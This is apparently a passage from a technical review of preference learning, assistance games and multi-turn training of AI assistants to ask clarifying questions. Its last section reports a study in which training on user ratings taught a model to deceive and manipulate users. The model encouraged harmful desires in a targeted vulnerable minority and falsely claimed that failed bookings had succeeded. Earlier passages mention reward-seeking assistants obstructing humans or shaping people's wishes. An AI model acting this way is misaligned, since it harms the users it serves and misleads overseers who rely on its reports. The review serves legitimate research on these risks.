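$$\frac{0.6\times0.40}{0.6\times0.40+0.4\times0.05}\approx0.92.$$

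A brief answer now earns 0.92, slightly more than the 0.9 from asking. Without the words, the probability that the user wants a brief answer falls to about 49%, and asking is clearly better. A policy that answers briefly when the words are present and asks when they are absent behaves exactly as if it had updated a belief, though it only follows a fixed rule from text to response.

This qualifies the first premise. Although $r(x,y)$ has no input for the user's identity, the prompt $x$ often contains clues to what she wants. Raters who see "quick question" will favour brief answers more than usual, and a reward model can learn that pattern. More rounds can teach the policy to interpret these clues more accurately. However, comparing single responses rewards a policy for using information already in the prompt and gives it little reward for obtaining more.

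A network can learn to do both. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, a simulated person has four options, each with a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward. On each of 50 turns, she suggests an option, a robot chooses that option or another, and she sees whether the chosen option gives a reward. The robot sees her suggestions and its own choices but never the rewards.

The robot's policy was a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier turns forward in its internal state. The researchers drew new payout probabilities for every simulated game and used PPO to train the policy to collect the highest total over the 50 turns. They ran 100 rounds of training, each with 5,000 games. The weights were fixed during a game, so the policy had to store anything it learned about the current payoffs in its internal state.

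One simulated person followed a win-stay, lose-shift rule, repeating an option that had just given a reward and otherwise switching at random. Alone, she did badly because she kept leaving good options after a single failure. But the robot could infer from her suggestions whether the last turn had given a reward. With its help, the pair earned on average 3.5 fewer rewards than they would have by always choosing the best option, close to the shortfall of 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy in the study. The robot also improved the results of the three other imperfect learners.

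In another version, the robot had to decide on each turn whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained policy first tried the options so that she could see the reward from each, then watched what she chose, and then used what her choices had revealed. Nobody programmed this sequence; it emerged in training because watching her raised the total reward later in the same game.

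Fixed weights therefore do not rule out property 2, or even purposeful information gathering. The result depended on how Chan and colleagues trained the policy, which faced a new hidden goal in every episode, acted throughout the episode and received credit for the total reward. In single-response RLHF, by contrast, the episode ends before the policy can use anything it finds out.

A belief learned this way depends on the simulated people in training. One simulated person usually picked the option with the best record so far but sometimes picked at random. A robot trained with the right model of her raised her total by about 2.1 payoffs per game. A robot trained to assume that she already knew the best option lowered it by about 4.0, leaving her worse off than with no robot.

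Repetition can also help an assistant learn to interpret another agent's behaviour. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study an assistant that interacts repeatedly with an informed human and sees only the human's actions. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for this setting. The assistant acts repeatedly with the human it is learning to understand, unlike in RLHF, where each round repeats a training procedure on pooled judgements from many raters.

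### How well language models update

Language models were not trained quite like the assistive bandit, so whether they update beliefs well has to be tested separately. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that simply placing earlier questions and answers in a model's context often produces beliefs that contradict those answers, so its method uses a separate procedure to keep the beliefs consistent with the answers.

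More recent evidence suggests that models update their beliefs much more accurately when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) told models how likely various measurements were for each of a set of invented protein families, then gave them a series of results and asked how likely each family was. Without reasoning, the probability the models gave to the correct family ended up at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian learner. With reasoning, the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal learner. In a game of twenty questions, the same model's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need procedures like the one in *BED-LLM*.

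The protein task's prompt stated how likely every observation was under every hypothesis, so the task leaves out the hardest part of understanding a user, which is estimating those likelihoods. For example, an assistant has to use what it has learned about how people talk to estimate how likely someone who wants a detailed answer is to write "quick question".

*BayesBench* (2026) comes closer to this problem by having models infer a user's type over several turns. Among seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones identified user types more accurately. But larger models could become too confident when predicting coin tosses. The models also judged a user more favourably when taking part in a simulated conversation than when only reading the same evidence. An assistant with this bias could form a different belief about what a person wants simply because it is talking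 to her.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' changing beliefs about an opponent with those that Bayes' rule prescribes. Early on, the beliefs researchers read from the models' internal activity followed the rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated, but both drifted from it as play continued. Property 2 requires uncertainty to last through the episode, so updating well in the first few messages is not enough to satisfy it.

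Models can also update reasonably well but choose poor questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, on identifying a hidden circuit. The model asked the most informative question available only 30% of the time. In a film task, it opened with the same pair of films in 38% of conversations and almost never asked the most informative question. These scores are based on information gain, so they do not directly show how much the poor questions leave a user worse off.

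### When assistants ask

To decide whether to ask a clarifying question, an assistant needs a decision rule as well as an accurate belief about the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game and adds such a rule to existing language models without further training. Its method, REVOIR, works in three steps.

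1. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user means, five in the main experiment, and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to sum to one, serve as the belief.
2. For each candidate question, the model simulates the user's answer under every hypothesis, updates the belief and estimates how good its next response would then be. It also estimates the value of responding immediately.
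3. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of reading and answering, is better than that of responding now. Otherwise it responds.

In the brief-or-detailed example, an assistant following the rule asks, because 0.9 is greater than 0.6. But if users can correct a wrong answer, it's often better to answer first, because only those who got the wrong answer have to reply. A brief answer would satisfy 60% of users immediately and the other 40% after a correction. If needing a correction lowers the value of an answer by $c$, the expected value of answering first is $0.6+0.4(1-c)$, which is more than 0.9 whenever $c$ is below 0.25.

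Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another grading the final answers from 0 to 1. They mainly compared it with ReAct, a common way of running a language model as an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions. ReAct lets the model ask questions but has no explicit belief and no penalty for asking. The table shows results for the small Llama-3.1-8B model, with REVOIR at its tightest limit on message length. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that optimizes for information gain instead of task reward.

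| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| REIGN | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |

With this model, REVOIR's answers were about as good as ReAct's, but it asked far fewer questions. It was also the only method that asked fewer questions when users could correct it. However, REVOIR used about four times as many tokens as ReAct when corrections were not allowed.

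Models trained to reason at length behaved differently. With GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very few questions once the reasoning effort was above the low setting, and its answers were less accurate than REVOIR's. More effort improved accuracy only slightly and irregularly. The researchers found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They infer that the models use the extra reasoning to improve the answer instead of considering whether to ask a question.

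REVOIR and ReAct ran on the same underlying models. With REVOIR's procedure, GPT-5.4-mini could list plausible intentions, predict how users would answer and judge the results well enough to benefit from asking questions, but it seldom did so with ReAct. Its training had not made it use these abilities by default.

That fits the worked example, in which comparisons can teach a policy not to ask, but it does not show that preference training caused the behaviour. The experiment varied the models' reasoning effort at inference time, not their training. Training on tasks with checkable answers might explain the habit equally well, because a model doing such tasks usually has nobody to ask. Llama-3.1-8B asked nearly four questions per conversation under ReAct, so not all chat models are reluctant to ask.

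An assistant that asks little can still do well. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately with more than minimal reasoning, it beat every interactive method, including REVOIR. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. Such an answer covers most of what a user might have meant but is longer, and the grading did not penalise length. The approach works for facts that fit in a list, but not when the assistant must choose between incompatible actions, such as deleting a folder of drafts or keeping it.

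The simulated users may also have made clarification look more useful than it is. People who judged 89 of the conversations agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases about whether the last answer was satisfactory. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected.

A second test used cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B and descriptions of other users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In this test REVOIR asked all its questions before starting to cook, and it looks only one question ahead. It could ask Alice which filling she wants, but it could not plan to make the crust while waiting for her to come home.

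To test how repeated feedback affects a model's willingness to ask clarifying questions, researchers would need to train copies of the same initial model for either one round or several. Raters would judge single responses in one condition and whole conversations in another. The researchers would then give all the trained models the same ambiguous requests.

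## Training on whole interactions

The robot in the assistive bandit learned to gather information because it trained on whole interactions with a person. Developers can also train language models on whole interactions by extending the preference learning episode beyond a single response. What the policy learns then depends on who or what supplies the other turns.

### Extra turns with a tool

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends iterative DPO to a language model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter. In each turn, the model reasons, writes code for the interpreter to run, and reads the output. It has up to six turns to reach a final answer.

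Each comparison is between two whole attempts at the same problem, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. If the model writes $a_t$ in turn $t$ after the history $s_t$, multi-turn DPO gives an attempt of $T$ turns the score

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and puts the difference between the two scores into the usual DPO loss. The sum covers only what the model wrote. The interpreter's output is part of the history, but the loss does not train the model to predict it.

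The researchers ran three rounds with about 20,000 prompts each. For every prompt, they drew 20 attempts from the current model and 10 from the previous one, then checked the final answers against the known solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, then 82.5%, then 83.9%. On the harder MATH test, it rose from 46.1% to 51.2%. Ordinary iterative DPO, which treats the interpreter's output as part of the model's own response, reached 81.7% on GSM8K and 48.9% on MATH.

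They also updated the reference policy after every round, which removes any fixed limit on total drift. Keeping the initial policy as the reference gave only 79.9% and 48.0%. Drift probably does less harm here because the reward comes from checking the final answer, which is harder to exploit than a learned score.

The model learns nothing about a hidden goal from the extra turns, because the prompt states the whole problem and everyone who might have typed it wants the same answer. The model does learn to seek information that helps with the task, since running a program can give it a number that it could not reliably work out alone, but this only reduces its uncertainty about arithmetic.

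Replacing the interpreter with a person would also undermine the loss. DPO works because one can read a response's reward off the policy's probabilities. For an attempt $\tau$ with several turns, Xiong, Shi and colleagues derive

$$r(\tau)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value that the best policy can reach from history $s$, and the expectation covers all the replies that might have followed turn $t$. Both attempts start from the same prompt, so $V(s_1)$ cancels. The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse each reply turned out than expected. An interpreter always returns the same output for the same code and history, so this sum is zero.

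People are less predictable. Suppose a model's brief answer is worth 1 to the 60% of users it satisfies and 0 to the rest. Its expected value is 0.6, so there is 0.4 of good luck when the user is satisfied and 0.6 of bad luck when the user is not. Multi-turn DPO leaves out the luck term and so attributes that luck to the model's words. The researchers accept that their loss is biased in conversations with people. They suggest estimating the missing term with a separate network but leave that to future work.

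### Simulated future turns with a user

CollabLLM gives the extra turns to a simulated user with a hidden goal. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a message $m$, sent after a conversation $h$ with a user whose goal is $g$, by how well the whole conversation is likely to turn out:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ stands for the turns that follow. To estimate this multiturn-aware reward, GPT-4o-mini plays a user who knows the goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The conversation reward $R^*$ adds up three things: how well the final result meets the goal, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another language model's score for how interactive the conversation was.

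In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not want. The simulated user objects, but the final program is still wrong. The trained model first asks which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, and its program passes every test. A judge that sees only the first message rates the complete program above the question, but the multiturn-aware reward is higher for the question.

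The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on document editing, programming and competition mathematics. In document editing, the hidden goal was an existing article, and the BLEU score measured how closely the wording of the final document matched it. The table compares two trained versions with the initial model and with the same model prompted to ask questions.

| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Programming (pass rate, %) | Mathematics (accuracy, %) |
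|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement of online DPO over prompting. In absolute terms, the gains are about 2 points on documents and programming and 4 on mathematics. A separate test on documents supports the central idea, since rewards that included simulated future turns did better than rewards based only on the current message, even when both had the same three components.

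The model trained on programming also asked more clarifying questions when answering questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, so some of its new clarifying questions were unnecessary.

In the trial with real people, 201 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users spent 10.4% less time than users of the initial model and 15.6% less than users of the model prompted to ask questions. One participant found the prompted model repetitive, and one CollabLLM user complained that it asked for information they had already given.

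### Rating a question by the answer it leads to

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) look only one exchange ahead. They suspect that chat models seldom ask clarifying questions because raters judge a question before seeing where it leads, and so prefer a complete answer that assumes too much. Their method delays the judgement until the user has replied and the model has answered.

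The method uses factual questions from Google searches to which different annotators gave different correct answers. A question about football, for instance, could refer to either of two sports. For each answer, the method simulates a user who expects that answer. It then compares asking a clarifying question with answering directly.

1. A trained simulator replies to the clarifying question on behalf of each user, knowing the answer that user expects.
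2. The model answers each user after reading the reply.
3. The clarifying question scores the share of users who get the expected answer, and the direct answer scores the share it satisfies immediately.
4. The response with the higher score becomes the preferred one in a training pair. A tie goes to the direct answer.

With three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this training improved the match between predicted and expected answers by 4–5% compared with standard preference labels. It also taught models to decide when to ask, improving the accuracy of that decision by 3%. GPT-4 simulated the users during evaluation, so these results are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

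The tie-breaking rule also puts almost no penalty on asking a question. Suppose a direct answer satisfies three of four users, and a clarifying question leads to the right answer for all four. Asking scores 1 and answering directly scores 0.75. If the burden of replying lowered each user's score by 0.3, asking would score only 0.7, and an assistant that accounted for this burden would answer directly.

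But averaging over users before ranking, as Zhang and colleagues do, lets a large gain for a minority outweigh a small loss for the majority. When CollabLLM makes pairs for DPO, it ranks responses under one hidden goal at a time and discards the size of the difference. In the earlier example of brief and detailed answers, 60% of such pairs would favour the immediate brief answer, although asking is better on average. PPO can avoid this problem for CollabLLM because it trains on the size of the reward.

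### How realistic the simulated user must be

Training on simulated conversations is useful only if the simulator behaves enough like real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. Every simulator used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the simplest version, they prompted the model to play a user. For another, they added personas to the prompt, such as an impatient user. For the most realistic version, they fine-tuned the model on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

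The simulator had access to its user's intent, but the assistant did not. After up to five turns, two language models that also had access to the intent scored the conversation. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the initial one on WildBench, a test made from real requests, and with real people. The last two columns give each trained assistant's score out of 100 in conversations with two of the simulators.

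| Simulator used in training | WildBench wins | Wins with people | With the role-play simulator | With the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | – | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 58.1% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Training with the role-play simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the initial one. This resembles over-optimisation of a reward model, except that the assistant has adapted to a simulated user's habits. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write well-structured messages, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get frustrated.

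Using a larger simulator helped significantly when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it was a role-playing model. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the initial assistant 75% of the time on WildBench. The gains were largest in creative writing, role play and editing. The choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding the user.

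CollabLLM also used a prompted role-player, yet its trial with people found a clear benefit. The two studies used different assistants, simulators and rewards, and collected people's judgments differently. CollabLLM's participants rated the finished document and the interaction as a whole. The 283 participants in Suh and colleagues' study compared two messages at every turn and continued from the one they preferred. They chose before seeing whether a clarifying question led to a better document. That method puts such questions at a disadvantage, so it may understate the benefit of training on whole conversations.

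### Training two players together

Work on assistance games started from the problem of a goal hidden from the assistant. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant together with a "principal", a second program that stood in for the human. On a small grid with ten objects of two kinds, the pair had to collect only one kind, and only the principal knew which. They shared the reward and could communicate only by moving around.

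Both players were recurrent networks, like the robot in the assistive bandit, and neither calculated a belief. Their weights changed only between episodes. In one version, each move by the principal reduced the reward by 0.4. A principal working alone earned 1.2 on average, and the trained pair earned 3.6, of which the assistant contributed 3.2. The total rose to 4.0 when the assistant knew the goal from the start, and fell to 2.0 when the assistant's network had no memory of earlier moves.

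In other versions, assistants learned to seek information and to ask questions through their movements. Woodward and colleagues then replaced the principal with real people, who scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone. Because the principal and assistant programs had trained together, the principal could adapt to how the assistant learned, which is the stronger form of property 4. But each version had only two possible goals, which were lemons or plums in the one that people played.

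### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues increased the number of possible goals to about $10^{400}$. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each location can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. The human sees a blueprint of the house, and the assistant has to infer it from what the human builds.

The reward is how much an action reduces the number of steps still needed to finish the house, so a correct placement earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability $p$, placing it has an immediate expected reward of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. Digging out the foundation requires little knowledge of the plan, while placing decorations requires a lot.

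PPO did badly at this game. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, and if one in ten is right, each placement loses 0.8 reward on average. The simplest way to improve is to stop building, which is roughly what PPO learned to do. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

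AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Chess has known rules and a known aim, but here the program knows neither the plan nor what the human will do next. Its network therefore makes four predictions from the history of the game:

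- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the human's next action;
- the assistant's best action;
- the total reward still to come.

The search uses the first two predictions to simulate the results of each possible action. Separate probabilities for each location are enough to estimate the immediate reward, because the number of steps left is a sum over locations. After each batch of games, training moves the predicted best action towards the action the search selected. It also adjusts the other predictions to better match what happened and the true blueprint, which is available during training.

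Training also needs a simulated human. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which had an expert player as the assistant. Programs that only maximised reward built much too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Programs that only imitated the recordings finished about 40%, because small errors accumulated. A method called piKL, which combines imitation with planning, finished about 75% and predicted individual actions nearly as well as imitation did.

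The table shows results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The first four rows use an imitation model as the human and the last four use piKL.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
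| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The pretrained and fine-tuned assistants follow the early stages of language-model training. In pretraining, a network that could not see the blueprints learned to predict the next action in 10,000 games played by a simulated human. Fine-tuning then trained it to imitate an expert assistant. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for fine-tuning, but had only nine recorded sessions with an expert. AssistanceZero could play as many simulated games as its training allowed, with a reward calculated from the true blueprint. Part of its advantage may therefore come from more feedback on how well it helped.

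In the trial with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice run, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When participants removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often learned from the correction and removed the others in the same episode, which impressed them.

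Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF. They argue that it usually compares single actions, and over half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements, so a rater would have to decide whether a step left is better than a step up. This is a good reason not to compare single steps, but raters could compare longer clips, as in the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, or whole building sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore showed that AssistanceZero beats imitation of a small number of sessions, but not whether it would beat preference learning on whole interactions.

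### Tracking goals without retraining

Both Minecraft and the grid game fix the list of possible goals in advance, but people in conversation often add or change goals as they go. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of the assistance game in which the person has a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. For example, someone who asks for cake ingredients may later specify a vanilla cake for twelve, then add that it must contain no dairy.

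The GOOD method runs on existing language models without further training. After each exchange, one model proposes new sets of goals and removes those that no longer fit. Another model compares the remaining sets in pairs, and the share of points each set wins serves as its estimated likelihood. A third model then uses the likely sets and a list of the doubtful ones to choose an action or continue the conversation.

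These shares measure rank more than probability. If set A beats B and C, and B beats C, their shares are 1, 0.5 and 0, whether the model thinks A is slightly or overwhelmingly more likely. The system can pick a leading hypothesis from these shares, but it can't use them to calculate whether a question is worth asking, which REVOIR can do.

The researchers tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household tasks and programming, with simulated users and language models as judges. In each area, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat a system that just read the whole conversation, at a slightly higher cost per exchange. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the scoring explicitly penalised systems that displayed no goals. In a small check, human evaluators' scores correlated strongly with the language model judges' scores, at 0.85 for actions and 0.99 for shopping baskets.

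In a separate test of 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison found the right answer every time it was among the candidates, while asking for the most likely candidate succeeded about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than the other methods. The method is weak when the right answer is missing from the candidates, because an assistant cannot give any probability to a goal it has not thought of.

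### What still separates the two approaches

Multi-turn training with a hidden goal closely resembles an assistance game. CollabLLM's goal $g$ corresponds to the parameter $\theta$, its simulator to the human model $\pi_H$, and its conversation reward to the shared total reward. The multiturn-aware reward, averaged over the goals that are still plausible, estimates a message's value in an assistance game, but covers only the next few turns. Laidlaw and colleagues propose nearly the same arrangement for language models, with a prompted model as the human, task descriptions as the hidden goals, and another model to judge whether the assistant completed the task.

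Whether an assistant has an explicit belief does not clearly separate the two approaches either. The assistants that Woodward and colleagues trained played an assistance game without an explicit belief. After training, AssistanceZero did just as well without tree search, when its network chose actions directly. Its goal predictions mattered while it was learning to help, but it didn't need to plan with them afterward.

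Those predictions may matter less for language models, because pretraining has already taught them a lot about what people tend to want. That could explain why ordinary reinforcement learning was enough for CollabLLM but failed in Minecraft, where the network was trained from scratch. But AssistanceZero differs from PPO in both prediction and planning, so comparing the two does not show how much each difference contributed. An explicit list of goals is also useful because a user could read it and correct a mistake before the assistant acts.

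The simulated human matters to both approaches, as it did in the assistive bandit. Once the simulator and the reward are fixed, more training adds no information about real people, just as with a frozen reward model. In Suh and colleagues' study, the useful information came from the real conversations used to build the simulator.

The simulator can also become outdated. People may respond differently to an assistant that asks questions than to the older chatbots in WildChat. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly as the assistant changes. Iterated feedback would then also keep the model of how people behave accurate, not only the model of what they prefer.

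The clearest remaining difference is the source of the reward. AssistanceZero calculates the reward from the true blueprint, so impressing the simulated human does not increase it. CollabLLM also checks the result against a hidden article, solution or set of tests, but it adds the judge's score for interactivity, which does not depend on the user's goal. This bonus, which an assistance game does not have, may be one reason CollabLLM asked for clarification when the request was already clear.

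Most real requests have no blueprint. Suh and colleagues use language models that read a description of the user's intent, but the assistant can learn to exploit those models' errors. A developer could instead ask real users to judge the whole conversation. The reward would then depend again on a person's approval, and an assistant rewarded for later turns might also gain by influencing what that person wants.

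The existing experiments answer some of the questions about these methods, but the most direct comparison is missing.

| Question | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Does it help to reward future turns? | CollabLLM, with and without simulated future turns |
| Does a more realistic simulator help? | Suh and colleagues, with only the simulator changed |
| Does it help to predict the goal and plan? | AssistanceZero against PPO, in Minecraft |
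| Does it help to list the user's goals? | GOOD against models that only read the conversation |
| Does solving an assistance game work better than learning from comparisons of whole interactions? | No direct test in these studies |

A fair test of the last question would give both methods the same initial model, simulated users and hidden goals. One assistant would train on the reward itself, and the other on raters' comparisons of complete conversations. Real users with their own goals would then have to judge the finished work, because the simulator and both assistants may make the same mistakes.

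## How people and models change each other over repeated feedback

Preference learning treats a label as a measurement of fixed preferences. It ignores what the rater has seen before, what she thinks her choice will do, and how the system gained her approval. These omissions begin to matter over many rounds, because earlier judgements shape the policy, and the policy's responses shape what people expect and approve of.

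Property 4 requires modeling the person as someone who responds to the assistant. She may choose her labels to teach it, her wishes may change as she uses it, or it may win her approval by influencing her, and a thumbs-up alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

### People who teach deliberately

A rater who knows that her choices train a model may choose strategically. If she thinks the model writes far too much, she may pick the shorter of two answers even when she slightly prefers the longer one. A reward model trained on that choice as a literal preference learns a preference she does not have. In an assistance game, the assistant can instead infer that she chose the shorter answer to teach it to write less.

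Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much this can matter. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B can take the next block either at the side or on top. A robot that assumes she thinks only about the building expects someone who wants B to choose the side half the time. If its prior probability for A is $b$, then after a side block it is

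$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b=1/4$ this gives 0.4, so the robot completes shape B. It also completes B if she places a block on top. Whenever $b$ is below one third, she has no move that gets shape A built. Assuming she is more rational does not help, because a perfectly rational builder who wants B still has two equally good moves.

A person who knows that the robot is learning from her would choose the top if she wanted B, because a side block might mislead the robot. A robot that expects her to reason this way therefore takes a side block as a sign that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games where both players can work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions.

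Other researchers had objected that a robot of this kind depends more on a correct model of the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it responds more to what she does, which gives her more control even if the model is wrong. The example supports both views. With $b=1/4$, a robot that expects teaching always builds the right shape for people who teach, while the literal robot is right 75% of the time. But people who want B and are not teaching choose the side half the time, and the robot that expects teaching then builds A. It is therefore right for only 62.5% of people who don't teach, while the literal robot is still right for 75%.

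### Wishes that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces the usual single, fixed reward function with a family of reward functions. The function that describes the person can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does, and two functions in the family can value the same event differently.

Suppose a user wants to learn to write her own reports. She values a lesson at 1 and a finished draft at 0.2. After a month of finished drafts, she has lost interest in learning, and the two values are reversed. An assistant that kept supplying drafts served her well judged by her present wishes, but badly judged by her original ones. More data about her would not settle which wishes should count. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change in this way. For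 instance, if later ratings count towards the total, a system can gain by moving people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

How developers store feedback also affects how soon a model adapts to a change in raters' preferences. Suppose every rater prefers detailed answers for seven rounds of equal size and brief ones in the eighth. Periodic RLHF pools all the comparisons, and brief answers have won only one in eight, so the reward model still scores detailed answers higher. Online RLHF updates on the newest batch and would adapt sooner. Neither version can distinguish people who changed their minds independently from people who got used to brief answers because of earlier policies.

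### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated training on ratings teaches a model to influence the people who give them. The experiments used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from users. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations, and KTO then updated the model using those ratings.

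The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training. Language models simulated the users, in conversations of one or two turns. The researchers chose four kinds of task in which they expected trouble.

| Task | Why a bad answer could earn a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | The user wants support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
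| Booking a trip | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a harmful action | A user who takes the action enjoys it and rates later messages higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the method explores only by random sampling. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

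In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad answers. The researchers then repeated the therapy task with a population in which only 2% of users did so. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which let the model distinguish them from other users, but the result also held without such an explicit clue.

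A small share is enough because a policy can treat different users differently. Suppose that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's approval by 0.4 and lowers anyone else's by 0.4. Encouraging everyone changes average approval by

$$0.02\times0.4-0.98\times0.4=-0.384,$$

while encouraging only the vulnerable users changes it by +0.008. That gain is tiny, but nothing offsets it. The model is using the same ability that lets a policy infer from "quick question" that a user wants a brief answer.

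Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they mixed public safety data into every round. Even at 75% of the training data, the safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task. It did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem had shrunk.

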